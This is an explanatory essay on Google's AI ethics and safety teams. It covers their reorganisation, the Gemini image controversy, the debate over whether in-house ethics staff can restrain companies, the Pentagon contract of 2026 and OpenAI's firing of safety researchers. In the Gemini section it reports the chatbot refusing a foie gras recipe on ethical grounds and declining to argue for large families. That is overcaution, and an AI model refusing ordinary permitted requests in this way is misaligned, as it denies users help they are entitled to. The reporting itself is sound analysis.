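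### What happened to the reviewers

In January 2023, before it launched Bard, Google laid off at least three members of its responsible AI team, including the head of governance and programs. The layoffs were part of about 12,000 job cuts across Google and its parent company.

A year later Gennai left her post. Dave (2024) reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that Google had divided her group of about 30 people, moving 90% of them to trust and safety, which fights abuse of Google's services, and leaving the rest where they were. Sara Tangdall, one of the group's most influential members, left for the software company Salesforce. Nobody appeared to have lost a job in the split, and a Google spokesman said the change would put the reviewers at the centre of established safety work. He would not say how the company would handle their reviews in future, and some of the staff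 did not know.

The group had lost influence before it was broken up. In 2022 Google had moved it into the compliance office, and some members feared that they would now spend more effort protecting Google than the public. By the end of 2023 a separate council at Google DeepMind was responsible for ethical reviews of the most advanced models. Dave also found that most teams still did not have to seek advice on the AI principles, although every project had to pass a privacy review. This is hard to reconcile with Google's statement that it reviewed all generative AI projects, unless the optional reviews were mostly for other kinds of work.

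In April 2024 Pichai announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would join DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the note, he also promised more testing and standard launch requirements for AI features.

Google then moved some of its responsibility staff away from the people building its models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Their work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots. Some feared losing access to the developers of Gemini, and Google refused their requests to transfer to research teams that were staying, according to Blueprint for Free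 Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on safety. It may do so, but two years earlier Pichai had considered it important for such staff to be close to model builders.

### Gemini's images

In February 2024 Google faced the opposite accusation, that it cared too much about ethics. By then it had renamed Bard to Gemini and added image generation. Gemini struggled to produce pictures of white people, even when historical accuracy required them, and showed racially diverse Nazis. Google stopped it from generating images of people for a time. Bloomberg reported in *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) that Google was laying off fewer than ten trust and safety staff while asking some of their colleagues to be available over a weekend to deal with Gemini's faults.

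Google's tests in 2022 found that Imagen tended to generate people with lighter skin. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* explained that Google tried to correct for this by altering users' requests before the model acted on them. That might help with a request for a picture of a doctor, which doesn't specify race, but it produces an obvious error when someone asks for German soldiers of the 1930s.

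Critics saw a political bias. *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024), a New York Times opinion column, collected examples from Gemini's text as well as its images. Gemini refused on ethical grounds to give a recipe for foie gras, but treated cannibalism as morally ambiguous. It would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. The column called "woke A.I." a technical description rather than an insult. Some critics went further and blamed the whole field of AI ethics.

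Mitchell argued in TIME that ethical work starts by asking how people will use a system and might misuse it, and then designing for those different situations. She credited Gemini's developers with foreseeing that a model might show too many white people. But they seemed to have applied one correction to every request, without distinguishing historical scenes from cases where diversity made sense.

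Mitchell's explanation fits how the images failed better than the idea that Google had simply done too much ethics. The critics were still right that an attempt to make the product fairer had caused the failure, so Google had not ignored bias. Mitchell also connected the episode to her own firing, writing that she and Gebru had warned about "exactly these kinds of issues" in language models. She overstated the similarity, because the stochastic parrots paper warned that models would absorb prejudice from their data, whereas Gemini's images failed because Google overcorrected for it. She acknowledged that she was guessing when she suggested that Google had given too little power to the people best at foreseeing such uses.

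## Can ethics staff inside a company hold it to account?

Mitchell has suggested that Google gave too little power to the people best at foreseeing misuse, which implies that such people could restrain a company if it let them. Some of her former colleagues doubt that any company will let them, at least where its main profits are at stake. Others think insiders can achieve more than outside critics. Research on ethics workers gives some support to both views and suggests that much depends on what powers these workers have.

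### Working from outside

Within a month of Gebru's exit, Alex Hanna, then still a member of the Ethical AI team, and Meredith Whittaker published a Wired essay against relying on corporate research, *Timnit Gebru’s Exit From Google Exposes a Crisis in AI* (2020). They argued that a handful of large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Amazon, control and fund the field. They concluded that research under this influence cannot answer the questions that matter most to the people AI harms, however sincere the companies' promises seem.

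An employer decides what its researchers may publish, which products it sells and who keeps their job. During the dispute over Gebru, a writer in The New Republic worried that Google could control what its own experts said publicly about the technology that was making it rich. A Google employee who knew the research review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads".

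Google's record mostly fits the view that ethics staff win arguments about small features and lose those about the core business. The Ethical AI team won its arguments over Gmail and face recognition, neither of which threatened search or advertising. But executives launched Bard over the objections of the people who had reviewed it.

Gebru's answer was to build her own institute. In TIME's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022), she said people harmed by technology should be able to "imagine the future that they want". By October 2026 she was talking more about the law. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accused AI executives of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. If she is right, an in-house ethics team may do harm by making self-regulation look credible.

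Outsiders still depend on insiders for much of what they know. An independent institute cannot examine an unreleased product unless the company agrees, and the public learned that Bard's reviewers had opposed its launch only because people familiar with the process told reporters. Independent research also needs money, and very few academics turned down Google's funding after the dismissals.

### A seat at the table

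Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has defended working from within. After selling DeepMind to Google in 2014, he tried to put the laboratory under a semi-independent board, but Google refused. He later told his biographer that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch", and that rules written years in advance would probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He chose to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that "when a safety issue comes up, you can help to decide it". These remarks appear in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), an essay by Alex Turner, a critic who was a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026.

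Insiders do see products while they are still easy to change, and the public probably hears less about their successes than about their defeats. On 11 February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among those selected. According to a Bloomberg report that Turner quotes, the decision followed an internal ethics review, but Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". That explanation gave the public no sign that ethics review had worked. There may be other such cases, so the known record could make in-house reviewers look weaker than they are. The same secrecy makes Hassabis's argument hard to test, because a company can always say that its staff prevented something worse.

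### What ethics workers say they need

A more demanding view is that in-house teams can work only with powers that managers cannot suspend under pressure. These include mandatory review early in a product's development, a right to publish, protection from dismissal and some outside check. Gebru had no right to publish. Bard's reviewers assessed the product but had no guarantee that their recommendation would reach the executives who made the decision.

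Ethics workers' accounts support this view. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. One of the four authors worked at Google Research. The companies are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how much of the evidence concerns Google.

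Most product teams were friendly to the ethics workers until their advice threatened a launch date. One former engineer said that at times no vice president would back the ethics team if it held up a launch. Companies also rewarded staff for hitting numerical targets, and fairness is hard to quantify. When one ethics worker recommended tools to check how a model performed for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, 80% or 85%. Gennai had mentioned the same two figures to her reviewers before Bard's launch.

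Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues wrote to ten product managers at large technology firms, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI team at their company.

Without formal authority, the ethics workers had to persuade people. One of them avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told product teams she was there to help them make a better product. Persuasion could work, but that depended on who was on the team, and anyone who pushed harder took a personal risk. Many interviewees cited Gebru as evidence of the danger for people from marginalised groups. Her exit clearly affected how others in the field saw their own jobs, although the interviews cannot show how many kept quiet because of it.

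A few interviewees described a stronger system, in which every product had an impact assessment at the start and a committee had to approve sensitive uses. Those who had been through these reviews usually liked them, and many others wanted AI ethics to work more like privacy and security checks. Google, too, was still stricter about privacy reviews than ethics reviews at the end of 2023.

The sample is small and may be skewed. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or freer to talk.

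Mandatory procedures can also fail if engineers think they are pointless. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on responsible AI (RAI) work at one technology organisation. The researchers sat in on 11 governance and project meetings and four working sessions in 2023, and interviewed team members. They had planned to improve the organisation's templates, checklists and audits, but found that staff resistance was the more pressing problem. They caution against generalising from a single organisation.

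Research across many companies shows a similar mix of progress and frustration. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. Responsible AI work had become more professional and routine, but staff often still lacked training and support from their organisations. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, so the review is partly the industry's assessment of itself, though not a flattering one.

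Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Researchers therefore know far more about what frustrates ethics staff than about whether a veto or a protected job makes products safer. The launch of Bard makes it plausible that stronger powers would help, but there is little evidence on how much.

### How Google rates

The latest independent rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), says it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release independently of executives. Bard's reviewers had faced the same problem three years earlier. The index gave Google DeepMind a C overall, or 2.01 points on a scale that runs up to 4.3, placing it third of nine companies, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. It gave the company a C- for governance and accountability. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology,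 asked seven experts to grade the companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and the companies' answers to a survey.

Google's written protections for employees who report problems are about as good as its rivals'. The Future of Life Institute scored its whistleblowing policy at 5.6 out of 10, against 5.7 for Anthropic's and 5.4 for OpenAI's. But Google has not published the policy, and the institute's experts thought the company's record fell short of it. The evidence they received mentioned "several high-profile dismissals" that Google had often framed as security or academic disputes. This description fits Gebru and Mitchell, though the evidence did not name them. The evidence also included a DeepMind engineer's claim that Google had unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account.

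The grade barely covers the Ethical AI team's main subjects. The index concentrates on catastrophic risks, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. It measures fairness mainly through standard tests of the models. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture, which is hard to observe. The C therefore rates the safety practices Google has documented and is only indirect evidence of whether its staff can change a product.

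According to the index, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development as their models approach dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary safety system was eroding before governments had created a durable alternative. Ethics staff who enforce voluntary rules have little to rely on once the company changes them.

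### The Pentagon deal

On 4 February 2025, Google removed two prohibitions from its 2018 AI principles, one on weapons designed mainly to injure people and the other on surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, said in a later interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". He explained that the world had become more dangerous, that Google needed to work with governments, and that it had always required benefits to substantially outweigh harms. His account describes the new principles better than the old ones, which had named things Google would not do.

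In early 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. To try to stop Google from agreeing to the Pentagon's terms, Turner wrote a petition to Jeff Dean, which more than 250 colleagues signed, most within a day or two. Dean had defended Google's treatment of Gebru in 2020. By 2026 he was Google's chief scientist and the most prominent sympathiser inside the company. He had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and in March 2026 he signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic.

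Turner used his holidays to draft 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules. The terms required human control over each use of force and barred using AI to pick out individuals from bulk data unless they were already under investigation. Seven senior employees, appointed by the chief scientist, would advise on military contracts. Executives could overrule them, but all of Google's AI staff would learn when they had from a yearly report. Turner suggested that Dean lead this group, but Dean did not take up the idea. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but they never gave him an assessment.

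Google signed the deal in April, although more than 600 employees had asked Pichai to refuse classified work. According to news reports that Turner quotes, the contract says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it requires the company to help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

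Turner left on 9 June. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, used sick leave and holiday to stop working the day after the deal became public. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She also objected to Google's contract with Israel, and said she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people.

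Google's managers defended the deal as "a responsible approach to supporting national security", saying that Google was providing access to its commercial models on industry-standard terms. There is a reasonable case for this, since democracies normally leave military decisions to governments rather than their suppliers, and Anthropic had suffered for its refusal. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, although he thinks Google could then have walked away. His best reply is that Google cannot apply Hassabis's own test, weighing the benefits of its technology against the harms, if it does not know what the military is using it for.

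Much of this story comes from Turner, who warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that the contract would otherwise have included some binding limits. The inference is weak because Dean may have pushed hard and still failed to get them. Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a company, and no public evidence links his departure to the deal.

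Turner does not mention Gebru in his shorter article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, but both employees objected to plans for technology that was central to Google's business, and both asked for more open decision-making. Google treated them very differently. Turner criticised the negotiations in an internal channel that senior staff read, collected signatures, had lunch with the chief scientist and left when he chose. He had far more freedom to object than Gebru but did not get a single binding limit into the contract, which suggests that protecting staff from dismissal is of limited use if nobody has to answer their objections.

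Turner was not on an ethics team, and his draft never went through a formal review, so his failure is little evidence of what official reviewers could have done. Google's tolerance of one critic also does not show whether it treated the engineer in the tribunal case fairly.

Collective pressure may have had more effect. The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after staff protests eight years earlier, in 2018. The legal brief that Dean and other researchers signed added to their doubts, but the new deal still went ahead.

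Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve and, eventually, legislation. His own review body would have fallen short of this because it could only advise. Existing legislation would probably not have helped him or Gebru. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect certain AI employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of those laws. Neither a paper about biased language models nor an objection to a lawful military contract is likely to count as such a report. The government also has a conflict of interest as an overseer when it is the customer asking for fewer limits.

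### The OpenAI firings

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak says OpenAI's complaint was about the manner of communication with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, and that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The closest parallel at Google is the dismissal of Mitchell, whom the company also accused of mishandling confidential material. In both cases the employer wrote the rules, ran the investigation and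 held much of the evidence, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the punishment was fair. The similarity does not show that OpenAI's charge was a pretext or that the company was following Google's example. But if Korbak's account is right, the firings could weaken outside checks as well as internal dissent, because evaluators such as METR need staff who can speak to them frankly.
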